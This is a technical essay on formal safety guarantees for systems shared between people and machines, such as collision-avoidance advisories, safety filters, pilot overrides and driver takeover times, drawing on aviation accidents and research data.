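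Now let d be the pilot's delay, a the acceleration, V the advised climb speed and H the height to gain. As long as the aircraft reaches V before it has gained H, the total time is

t = d + H/V + V/(2a).

ACAS X aims to prevent *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The standard pilot needs 5 + 4 + 1.55 = 10.55 seconds to gain 100 feet. A pilot who starts at 8 seconds has gained only about 26 feet at 10.55 seconds. The table also includes two pilots who accelerate half as hard.

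| Pilot's response | Time to gain 100 ft | Height gained after 10.55 s |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 5 s, a quarter of gravity | 10.55 s | 100 ft |
| Starts at 5 s, an eighth of gravity | 12.11 s | 62 ft |
| Starts at 8 s, a quarter of gravity | 13.55 s | 26 ft |
| Starts at 8 s, an eighth of gravity | 15.11 s | 13 ft |

If another aircraft in level flight arrives at the original height after 10.55 seconds, only the standard pilot will have gained 100 feet by then. In this case, a three-second delay reduces the height gained more than halving the acceleration does.

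In Cleaveland and colleagues' formulas for the safe regions, the aircraft begins to accelerate at time zero, with no term for the pilot's delay, so the formulas describe the flight from the moment the pilot acts. To allow for the 5-second delay, an engineer has to apply them to where the two aircraft will be when it ends. If the engineer used their positions at the time of the alarm, the calculation would show the pilot's aircraft gaining 100 feet within 5.55 seconds of the alarm, far sooner than the standard pilot can manage.

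### Proofs that let the other aircraft manoeuvre

Earlier ACAS X proofs assumed that the other aircraft, called the *intruder*, flew in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues relax this assumption by using *hybrid games*, which combine separate decisions by two players with the continuous motion of their aircraft. In one version, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration any number of times, up to a limit. In another, it can change how fast the aircraft close on each other horizontally, up to a maximum, but cannot turn round.

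ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the pilot cannot wait to see what the intruder does. The winning strategy is to allow for the worst case. If the advisory normally calls for an acceleration of g/4, the pilot accelerates at g/4 + c, where c is the intruder's maximum acceleration. For example, if c is g/8, the pilot accelerates at 3g/8. The relative acceleration between the two aircraft is then at least g/4, even if the intruder accelerates in the same direction. The theorem assumes the pilot's aircraft is capable of this, so it doesn't cover an intruder that can outmanoeuvre that aircraft.

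The game proofs therefore assume less about the intruder but can require more of the pilot. They prove that a safe choice exists, which is weaker than proving that every choice is safe. The theorem has the form "there is an acceleration for this aircraft such that, for all permitted accelerations of the intruder, no near collision occurs", so the guarantee does not cover a pilot who makes a bad choice. Cleaveland and colleagues state that not every acceleration the pilot might choose is safe, since the pilot may not be paying attention.

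Some of Cleaveland and colleagues' proofs depend on the pilot following two advisories. A system limited to advice that would stay safe forever would have to give strong advice early and often. They warn that this could distract pilots and lead them to ignore the alerts. They therefore call an advisory *safeable* if it is safe for a short time and a later advisory can then keep the aircraft safe. This lets the system start with milder advice, but if the later advisory strengthens the first, the pilot has to meet the stricter figures of 3 seconds and a third of gravity.

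### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, the predecessor of ACAS X. TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. But an air traffic controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they did. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

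The two TCAS advisories were compatible, and the aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had followed them, although Cleaveland and colleagues describe the crash as a failure of TCAS. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory, but their safety also depended on the other crew. A proof that assumes the intruder flies straight does not apply to such an encounter. A hybrid-game proof could apply only if the Tupolev's manoeuvre stayed within the limit c and the Boeing's crew descended hard enough to outpace it.

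The collision also shows that an assumption about how a person will act can fail when someone else gives them a conflicting instruction. Pilots normally have good reason to obey controllers. In November 2002, EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, instructed pilots in its *ACAS Safety Letter* to follow the advisory and tell the controller as soon as possible. It warned that inappropriate responses seriously reduce the safety benefit.

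### How often pilots follow the advice

For years, there was no reliable figure for how often pilots followed collision-avoidance advisories. *TCAS RA Survey*, on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary, reports that earlier estimates of advisories not followed ranged from 1% to 35%. The voluntary survey it describes received 3,800 responses from pilots in 90 countries, but pilots who volunteer may not be typical, and they may misremember what they did.

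Radar provides more direct evidence. When TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft's transponder can report it to a radar station on the ground. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) covers 12 months of these recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. They contained 1,256 first advisories in over nine million flight hours, or roughly one every 7,000 hours, so most pilots get little practice outside a simulator.

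They examined the 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. Of these, 144 told pilots only to avoid certain vertical speeds. The radar messages did not include those limits, so the researchers could assess only the other 1,032. Their first test, Method A, compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory required. After 8 seconds, crews were following 38% of the assessed advisories and flying the opposite way in 34%. Among advisories that lasted 12 seconds or more, the figures after 12 seconds were 55% and 17%.

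*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder to pilots and controllers from IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, repeated the 38% and 34% figures and called the trend alarming. But Method A is stricter than the standard pilot model. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS tells the crew to climb. A standard pilot waits 5 seconds and then accelerates for 3, which changes the vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute, so at the 8-second check the aircraft is still descending at about 50 feet per minute. Under Method A, this crew would not count as following the advisory, and could count as flying the opposite way, even though it responded as the proof assumes.

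The same problem affects advisories to level off, which made up 65% of the total. With a standard pilot, an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute would still be climbing at about 550 feet per minute after 8 seconds. Level-off advisories account for 315 of the 348 responses that Method A classed as opposite. Many of those crews were probably levelling off but had not finished.

Michalski and Drozdowski therefore devised Method B. It gives the pilot 5 seconds to react, calculates the vertical speed that an acceleration of a quarter of gravity could then produce, and allows an error of 300 feet per minute. It counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction since the advisory.

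| Response | Method A, 8 s | Method A, 12 s | Method B, 8 s | Method B, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No measurable response | No such category | No such category | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Advisories assessed | 1,032 | 875 | 894 | 803 |

The overall figures for Method B cover fewer advisories, but a breakdown of 1,029 in the same study gives the same 55% after 8 seconds. Correcting the test removes nearly all the opposite responses, but almost half of crews still fall short of the standard pilot. Method B is the better test of the ACAS X assumption because it uses the delay and acceleration that ACAS X assumes. The radar data update only every 4 seconds, so the exact time of each advisory is uncertain. Michalski and Drozdowski say that data recorded on board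 may be needed to decide which method is the more accurate measure of pilots' responses.

The average also masks low compliance in the cases where a response matters most. For advisories to climb or descend, compliance was at most about a third under either method. Only 38 of these advisories went to aircraft in level flight, the situation in the calculation above. Under Method B, 2 of those crews followed the advisory, 11 responded too weakly, 24 showed no measurable response and 1 went the opposite way. These numbers are small, but they are a reason not to use one compliance rate for every kind of encounter. Compliance was higher when the aircraft was already moving in the advised direction.

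Later advisories matter too, because a safeable advisory may depend on them. The study recorded about 30 cases in which a second advisory strengthened or reversed the first. Crews did not respond correctly in over half of them.

### What the radar figures mean for the proofs

The figures show that pilots often do not respond as the ACAS X theorems assume, at least with TCAS II, the older system used by the aircraft in the study. This does not make the theorems false. ACAS X chooses its advice differently, so pilots may respond to it differently. Still, the specification assumes the same initial response from them, and a designer would need evidence from ACAS X flights before assuming that they do better.

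The figures also don't mean that almost half of the encounters were near-collisions, because many advisories leave room for a late or weak response, and level-off advisories often go to crews who already plan to level off 1,000 feet from the other aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski looked separately at close encounters with a single advisory, using Method A's categories. When TCAS told crews to descend, the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically in the 4 cases where crews complied, and 295 feet apart in the 12 where the response was too weak. In the 2 cases where crews went the opposite way, the distances were 50 and 69 feet. Separation was smaller when compliance was worse, as one would expect, but there are too few cases to estimate the risk reliably.

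A designer could instead prove safety for a pilot who responds more slowly and less strongly. The proofs treat acceleration as a symbol, so an engineer can replace a quarter of gravity with an eighth without redoing them. If the engineer also allows a delay of 8 seconds, the aircraft needs 15.11 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the system would have to give the alarm about four and a half seconds earlier. It would then give more alarms, including some for aircraft that would have passed safely. Cleaveland and colleagues' warning about distracted pilots would apply, and designing for slow, weak responses could make them more common.

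Under Method B, 90% of responses after 8 seconds were in the right direction, including weak and excessive ones. A proof that assumes a slower, gentler pilot could cover some of the weak responses, but no choice of delay or acceleration can cover the 9% of crews who showed no response or the 1% who went the wrong way.

The proofs also assume that the system is on. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696, or 0.6%, with TCAS in a mode that warns of traffic but gives no advice on avoiding it. They believe crews had selected the wrong mode in most of these cases. On another 1,715 flights, or 1.4%, TCAS was not operating. A compliance rate calculated from advisories excludes these flights, because TCAS gave their crews no advice to follow.

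### Automatic response

Another option is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews fail to follow more than 40% of advisories correctly, and presents two functions to improve this. AP/FD TCAS lets the autopilot follow the advisory, or guides the pilot if the autopilot is off. TCAS Alert Prevention makes an aircraft approach its assigned height more gently when traffic is nearby, which avoids some level-off advisories.

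The autopilot can shorten the delay d. If it started the manoeuvre after 1 second and accelerated at the same quarter of gravity, the aircraft would gain 100 feet after 6.55 seconds, 4 seconds sooner than with the standard pilot. The proof would then have to assume instead that the autopilot is on and that nobody disconnects it during the manoeuvre. This assumption is probably easier to satisfy, because the crew only has to leave the autopilot on. It could still fail in a case like Überlingen, if a crew disconnected the autopilot to obey a controller.

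The radar study does not show how much automatic response helps. Michalski and Drozdowski compared aircraft families and found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing, but they did not separate aircraft that respond automatically from those that leave the manoeuvre to the pilot. A useful follow-up would compare these two groups and record how often crews disconnect the autopilot, since the new guarantee would depend on that.

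## Who has the last word: the person or the safety filter

If an autopilot flies the avoidance manoeuvre, the guarantee depends on the crew leaving it on. A designer could remove that assumption too by making the autopilot impossible to disconnect. This helps when the crew would be wrong to disconnect it, but does harm when the autopilot is wrong and the crew can't take over.

A *safety filter* is a component that checks each command and changes or blocks any that would break a safety condition. The shop's 100-dollar check is a simple example. The filter can act after the person, so that the machine carries out only what the filter sends, or before the person, who can then replace the filter's output.

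### Two orders of control

Let S be a set of safe states. From each state in S, at least one available command keeps the system in S. For the car at the stop sign, these are the states in which it still has room to stop. Assume the filter always finds such a command.

Suppose the system starts in S and the filter acts last. Whenever the system is in S, the filter sends a command that keeps it there at the next step, whatever the person asked for. By induction, the system never leaves S. The proof assumes nothing about the person, so the guarantee holds under any human behaviour. It does assume that the sensors report the true state, the model correctly predicts what each command will do, and the actuators carry out the commands they receive.

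If the person acts last, the induction step fails, because the machine carries out the person's command instead of the filter's. The system still stays in S if the person keeps the filter's command or replaces it only with commands that also lead to S. Most commands lead to S when the system is far from the edge, so many overrides are harmless, but at the edge there may be only one command that does. For example, a car with just enough room to stop must brake at full strength, and a driver who cancels the braking for half a second takes it out of S.

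The filter's guarantee covers only runs that start in S, so a single override that takes the system out of S can end the guarantee for the rest of the run, even if someone turns the filter back on.

Many machines have several layers of control. A safety filter may act on the joystick's commands but still have an off switch, so the person has the last word. Anyone judging a safety guarantee has to find the control that can override all the others.

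### How a filter finds a safe command

*Runtime assurance* means checking a controller while it runs and replacing its commands when they become dangerous. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a well-known form, the Simplex architecture. An unverified, high-performance controller runs the machine until a monitor detects a threat to safety, and then a verified backup controller takes over. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers, but not the main controller, so it may be a neural network or a person.

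The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, ensure this with a filter that always stores a safe plan, such as a sequence of commands that brings a robot to a halt. When a new command arrives, the filter predicts the state it would lead to and samples many possible plans from there. If at least one is safe, the filter passes the command and stores that plan. If none is, it blocks the command and carries out the first step of the stored plan, which is still safe. Either way the filter ends the step with a safe plan, so by induction it always has one. The filter needs a safe plan at the start, and the plans must be long enough for the robot to stop.

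This filter can block a safe command if its samples miss every safe plan. This mistake limits the person's freedom somewhat but does not endanger anyone, and Park and colleagues bound its probability. For example, if 5% of the possible plans were safe, 100 independent samples would all miss them only 0.6% of the time.

A *shield* enforces a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In *Reachability-based Human-in-the-Loop Control with Uncertain Specifications*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues built a similar filter for a person parking a small robot car by remote control. The car must always avoid obstacles and must eventually enter one of two parking spaces and stay there. At each step, the filter computes, for each space, the set of commands that keep parking there possible. If the driver's command is in either set, the filter passes it.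 Otherwise, the filter chooses a nearby command from one of the sets, favouring the space the driver seems to want.

Gao and colleagues prove that at least one parking space always remains reachable, whatever the driver does. The filter enforces the safety half of the rule but only keeps the liveness half possible, because a driver can stop in the middle of the car park and never park without breaking any constraint.

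A *control barrier function* uses a number instead of a logical rule. It is a function h of the state that is zero or more when the state is safe, such as the gap between a tool and an obstacle minus a required margin. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall in one step:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If h starts at h₀ ≥ 0, then after n steps it is at least (1 − γ)ⁿh₀, which is never negative. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter looks for the one nearest to the person's:

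minimise ½‖u − u_person‖² over all commands u that satisfy the barrier condition and the machine's own limits.

If the person's command already satisfies every constraint, it is the solution, and the filter passes it unchanged.

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) use a filter of this kind on a robot whose arms an operator controls through a virtual-reality headset. The robot has to operate one switch without touching the one next to it. The filter keeps the tool 5 cm from the neighbouring switch, with γ = 0.35 and a new command about every 0.02 seconds.

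For example, a tool moving in two dimensions is 7 cm from the wrong switch, so h is 20 mm. The operator commands 0.5 m/s towards the switch and 0.2 m/s sideways, which would bring the tool 10 mm closer in one step. The barrier condition permits only 0.35 × 20 = 7 mm, or 0.35 m/s. The filter therefore sends 0.35 m/s towards the switch and leaves the sideways speed at 0.2 m/s, because changing that would take the command further from what the operator asked for. Now h is 13 mm, and the condition permits 4.55 mm in the next step. If the operator keeps pushing, the tool slows smoothly instead of stopping abruptly at the margin. After four steps, h is 3.6 mm and the fastest permitted approach is about 0.06 m/s.

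The real filter solves this problem for the speeds of 14 arm joints at once. It uses a linear approximation of the barrier condition, so it checks each command again against the exact geometry before sending it.

### Pilots who tried to break the limits

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put a filter based on barrier functions on VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. It does not solve an optimisation. Instead it predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, and takes the smallest safety margin along that path as h. The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. The filter then mixes two commands:

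command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies the aircraft. At the edge of the safe set, h is 0 and λ is 1, so the backup flies alone. Since the backup manoeuvre never leaves the safe set, the aircraft cannot leave it either, whatever the pilot commands. The constant β sets how late the filter intervenes.

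Over five flights in September 2024, pilots deliberately flew toward an altitude floor, an altitude ceiling and a geofence (a boundary on the map), and pulled hard on the stick to try to exceed a g-force limit. The aircraft passed all 14 test points. In the altitude test, λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. But the aircraft bobbed up and down near the limits as control passed back and forth. A filter that cut the pilot's share more sharply would reduce this, but the researchers chose not to use one.

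The measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter had capped the commanded g-force, and in the researchers' model the aircraft never overshoots its command, but the real actuators are more complicated. The researchers suggest adding a margin or using a better model. The theorem is correct, but it applies to the modeled aircraft, which flies without wind and has no mass distribution.

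Fourteen successes are also a small sample. Even if the tests were independent and typical of later use, they would give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%. In one test, the pilot ended the run by taking over from the filter. The proof covers every command the pilot gives through the filter, but not disengaging it.

### A ground-collision system with an override

The US Air Force has much more experience with Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s. It follows the Simplex pattern. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page, the pilot doesn't need to act but can override the system.

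The property "this aircraft never flies into the ground" therefore holds only if the pilot doesn't override the system. It also doesn't exactly match the specification. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system may not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, even to avoid hitting the ground.

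To meet the second requirement, Auto GCAS waits until only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid impact. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, traces this figure to flights in which test pilots flew towards terrain and rated the time remaining by how anxious it made them. In interviews, pilots said that the system does not act sooner than they would have. The 15 pilots in the study had all flown the system during its development, so they may have viewed it more favourably than most pilots would. Still, if the filter acts only after a competent pilot would have, that pilot seldom has reason to override it.

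Airman Magazine reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. In service, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet. The override does no harm in such a case, because an unconscious pilot can't use it. It matters more when a pilot is awake but disoriented and believes the aircraft is climbing. The number of saves does not measure how often pilots override the system, or how often they are right to.

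Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would also start fitting the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

### A humanoid robot at two switches

Liu and colleagues' robot uses such a filter with a map built from camera images. Before the operator starts, the robot's head camera records the scene, and the software turns the neighbouring switch and the walls into boxes that the tool must avoid. It leaves out the target switch, which the tool has to touch, and does not update the map afterwards.

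The operator made 12 attempts, six from each of two standing positions. In each attempt, the operator tried to work the target switch and then deliberately pushed the tool towards the other switch. The robot worked the target switch in 10 attempts and never worked the wrong one. Both failures happened when the operator changed targets, and the operator attributed them to the arm's reach.

The filter modified the operator's command in 8.45% of eligible control cycles at the first position and 26.78% at the second. The tool probably spent more time near the boundary at the second position, because the arm's resting pose was only 12.30 cm from the wrong switch there, compared with 28.49 cm at the first. An intervention rate is therefore weak evidence of how careful the operator was unless the geometry is the same.

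The gap to the wrong switch never fell below 50.00 mm in the commanded poses, but it fell to 49.04 mm in the poses the robot measured, because the arm lags slightly behind its commands. The margin has to cover this lag as well as any error in the map.

In one attempt, the tool moved past the edge of a box, where the filter could no longer construct its constraints. The filter held the arm still for 61 seconds, until the operator asked for a manual return. Stopping is a good response for an arm beside an unpowered switch, as in this laboratory, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent way to stop.

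Liu and colleagues tested an out-of-date map only in simulation and on a different task, pressing a button with a finger. They moved the panel but left the filter with the old map. After a 30 mm sideways shift, the robot still pressed the button safely. After a 5-degree rotation, it went through every stage of the task but never pressed the button. It made no forbidden contact in either run.

In those two runs, a wrong map at worst kept the robot from completing its task, but a larger error could easily be dangerous. Suppose the wrong switch is really 60 mm closer than the map shows. When the tool touches it, the filter still calculates a gap of 60 mm, which is more than the 50 mm it requires, so it does not intervene, and the proof still holds for the boxes in the map.

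### When the filter is wrong

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are the best-known case of a wrong sensor reading causing an automatic system to act against the crew. MCAS, the flight-control software, was meant to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew raised it again with the electric trim switches. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

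Suppose Boeing had proved that MCAS always lowers the nose when the measured angle is too steep. That theorem would have held even during the 737 MAX crashes, but the assumption that the measured angle matched the real one failed. A filter with the last word enforces its rule against every human command, so when a sensor reading is false, it overrides the crew's correct commands too.

Strictly speaking, the pilots had the last word, because two switches cut off the electric trim, and with it MCAS. A different crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew, who had learned of MCAS after the first crash, used the switches. But the aircraft was then flying so fast that they could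 not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They turned the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

The redesign that US regulators approved in 2020 compares the readings of two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column. Comparing the sensors makes the assumption that their readings are correct more likely to hold, and the other two changes limit the damage when it fails.

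Even with perfect sensors, a filter can enforce the wrong specification. In Tsai and Hariri's driving simulation, faulty commands made cars skip checkpoints or enter restricted areas without endangering anyone on the road. A Simplex filter that checked only for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The success rate with this filter was 0.44, the same as with no filter. A filter that also checked the mission's rules raised it to 0.73. A filter that checks only for danger is too permissive, and a person with the last word could in principle catch what it misses.

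Other filters are too strict. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) evaluated a ground-collision avoidance system for light aircraft. It prevented a crash in 98.45% of more than 60,000 simulated scenarios. They then ran it on position data from over 8,000 real flights by small Cessnas near Los Angeles. The system would have intervened unnecessarily at least once in 34.05% of those flights, mostly close to airports, where pilots descend towards the ground on purpose.

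If 1 flight in 100,000 were about to hit the ground, then in every 100,000 flights this system would intervene needlessly in about 34,000 and with good reason in one. When the pilot and the filter disagreed, the pilot would almost always be right. A needless climb usually does far less harm than a crash, so the number of disagreements alone can't determine who should have the last word. But pilots would struggle to land if they could not override this system, and if they could, they would soon learn to do so without thinking. Auto GCAS avoids much of this problem by waiting until the last 1.5 seconds to intervene.

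### Compromises

A *time-limited override* gives the person control for a fixed period, after which the filter resumes. The time limit alone doesn't guarantee safety, because the person can take the system out of S before the period ends, so the override also needs a margin. If a robot's tool can move at up to 0.5 m/s and stop at once, an override of 0.2 seconds can move it 100 mm. The system can safely allow the override only when the tool is more than 100 mm beyond its required gap. A car would also need room to brake afterwards, as in the earlier braking example. If the filter is wrong, its error returns when the override ends, as it did for the Lion Air crew, who in effect had a series of five-second overrides.

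Another option is to let the person override the filter only within a safety margin. The robot could have an outer limit 100 mm from the wrong switch, which the operator may cross, and an inner limit at 50 mm, which nobody may. Only the inner limit then holds whatever the operator does. This suits a filter that is reliable but cautious, because the operator can recover most of the space it needlessly rules out. It gives no protection against a bad sensor if both limits depend on the same reading, since a 21-degree error would carry an aircraft across both at once.

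People can also set the limits instead of overriding individual actions. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, proposes this for systems that act too fast for anyone to check each decision. Automatic monitors flag unusual behaviour, and people adjust the limits at their own speed. Manheim presents this approach as a stopgap that falls short of proof. Even where a proof exists for each set of limits, changing the limits can break the invariant. If someone raises an altitude floor from 18,700 to 20,000 feet while an aircraft is at 19,000, the aircraft is outside the new safe set, and the new proof does not apply until it climbs into that set.

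The third compromise is an *explicit, recorded exit* from the guarantee. The person can switch the filter off at any time by a separate, deliberate action, which opens an entry in the system's log. The system closes the entry and turns the filter back on only after checking that the state is in S. Because each step keeps the system in S while the filter is on, the designer can prove a weaker invariant for any human behaviour: at every moment, either the system is in S or the log shows an open exit. The check on return still depends on the sensors, so a system whose sensor has failed should not be able to switch the filter back on by itself. Similarly, after Liu and colleagues' robot stops at the boundary, the operator must recalibrate it and explicitly authorise it to continue.

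This invariant is weak, because a person who permanently turns the filter off still satisfies it. But it makes the assumption about the person measurable. The log records how often people act outside the guarantee and what happens next. For years, this kind of record was missing for pilots' responses to collision advisories. Engineers can also use the log to count how often the filter was wrong.

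An exit is useful only if the person knows it exists and can control the machine after taking it. The Lion Air crew did not know about theirs, and the Ethiopian crew could not control the aircraft after taking it. When both conditions are met, an exit is probably the best choice if the main danger is an unconscious or inattentive person, who will not use it. It is a poor choice if the main danger is a determined person, such as a pilot who means to fly into forbidden airspace. In that case the filter needs the last word, and the designer has to put the effort into independent sensors and a specification that allows for emergencies.

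## Handing control back to a person in time

A person starts an override, but a machine can start a handover by requesting help when it reaches a situation it can't handle. The person may be reading when the request comes, so whether the guarantee still holds depends on how early the machine makes the request and what it does if nobody responds.

### A controller that asks for help

In 2014, Li, Sadigh and colleagues, in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, presented an algorithm that builds such a machine from a specification. Their example is a self-driving car that has to follow another car without losing sight of it. No automatic controller can always do this, because a third car may pull in and block both the view and the way. The algorithm therefore produces an automatic controller that drives and an advisory controller that decides when to ask the driver to take over.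 The design has to meet four criteria:

- *Monitoring*: the advisory controller decides from what it has observed so far, without relying on predictions.
- *Minimally intervening*: it calls on the driver only when necessary, and minimises a cost that reflects both the risk of failure and the effort of human driving.
- *Prescient*: it warns the driver at least T steps before any failure-prone state, where T stands for the driver's response time.
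- *Conditionally correct*: the automatic controller operates correctly until the warning and for the next T − 1 steps.

If a step lasts half a second and T is 10, the driver gets at least 5 seconds' notice, and the automatic controller must drive correctly for the first 4.5 seconds.

To find the warning points, the algorithm treats the other cars as an opponent. Since no controller can always satisfy the specification, the opponent has a *counterstrategy*, a plan that forces a violation however the controller replies. The algorithm represents this plan as a graph, in which each node is a situation and each arrow is a move by the other cars together with a legal reply. A node is failure-prone if the controller has no legal reply there, which breaks a safety property, or if the node lies on a loop in which some goal is never met, which breaks a liveness property.

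The algorithm then deletes the failure-prone nodes and every node within T − 1 steps of one. In the rest of the graph, it looks for a set of arrows whose removal cuts every path towards failure. These arrows, which represent moves by the other cars, are the warning points. The automatic controller can satisfy the whole specification as long as the other cars make none of these moves. If they do, the advisory controller immediately calls on the driver to take over.

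Many sets of arrows would do, so the algorithm gives each arrow a weight and picks the set with the lowest total. An arrow leaving node q usually has the weight

p × l / c,

where c is the number of moves the other cars could make at q, l is the number of steps from q to the nearest failure, and p is a penalty the designer chooses. A large c makes any one bad move less likely. A large l means an early warning, which keeps the driver at the wheel for longer. In the car-following example with T = 1, the result is three warning points at the start. The advisory controller calls the driver if the third car moves up one or two squares while the car in front stays put, or if it moves up two squares while the car in front moves on.

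The theorem doesn't cover what happens after the person takes over. Li and colleagues allow the driver to respond to the road in any way, and the driver's commands replace the controller's, so a driver who takes over in time may still hit the third car. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens if nobody has taken over by the deadline of T steps. The car may then be in a failure-prone state, where the four criteria don't require the controller to do anything in particular.

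A designer can extend the proof past the handover by leaving some protection on. In the earlier braking example, a car 90 metres from an obstacle would not hit it, whatever the driver did for 1.5 seconds, because the automatic brakes then took over. That guarantee holds after a handover only if the emergency brakes stay active.

### How long people take

Li and colleagues take T as given. The only figures they cite are reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, from a 1982 report on how drivers respond to things on the road. A driver who has been reading has to look up, work out what is happening, take the wheel and choose an action, so *takeover time* is usually longer than reaction time.

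In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeovers, most of them in simulators. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong and there was no urgency. Drivers who had only been monitoring the car took about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6, while those who had been reading took about 3 to 21 seconds, with a median of 6.1.

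A fast response is poor evidence that the driver had enough time. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after a takeover. Most studies measure the time until the driver first touches the wheel or pedals, but a proof must account for the time until the driver has effective control.

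To see the effect of T, suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) and takeover times have a median of 4.5 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. The figures below come from a log-normal distribution with σ = 0.6, chosen for illustration.

| T | Chance that the driver needs longer | Distance covered in T |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 s (the median) | 50% | 163 m |
| 5.4 s (the mean) | 38% | 195 m |
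| 10 s | 9% | 361 m |
| 18.2 s (the 99th percentile) | 1% | 657 m |

If T is set to the median takeover time, half of all handovers come too late. Using the mean helps only a little. Setting T to the 99th percentile requires four times the distance that the median does, and a driver who gets one request a day would still miss the deadline three or four times a year. With this longer T, the car also has to predict trouble 657 metres ahead from weaker evidence, so it will make more unnecessary requests. In Li and colleagues' method, a large T may make any warning impossible, because the theorem assumes that the car starts at least T steps from any failure-prone state.

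The 99th percentile is also hard to measure. In a study with one takeover from each of 26 drivers, there is a 77% chance that nobody is slower than the true 99th percentile. A designer needs 299 independent takeovers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one slower than that.

Another option is to estimate T for each driver at each moment. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* page describes a prototype in which a neural network predicts how the driver would take over, including how quickly. A controller then alerts the driver with sound, light or vibration when their attention is too low. The researchers measured the network's uncertainty and built the controller to meet its requirements despite that uncertainty. This could avoid using the slowest driver's T for everyone, but the guarantee then depends on the measured uncertainty also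 holding for new drivers on real roads.

### The 10-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets timings for a handover. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads with a barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand*. Within 4 seconds, it must escalate the warning and, unless the car is standing still, include a vibration or similar physical signal. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must begin stopping the car, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began.

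For a planned event, such as the exit from a motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The demand must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit if the car keeps its speed until it brakes.

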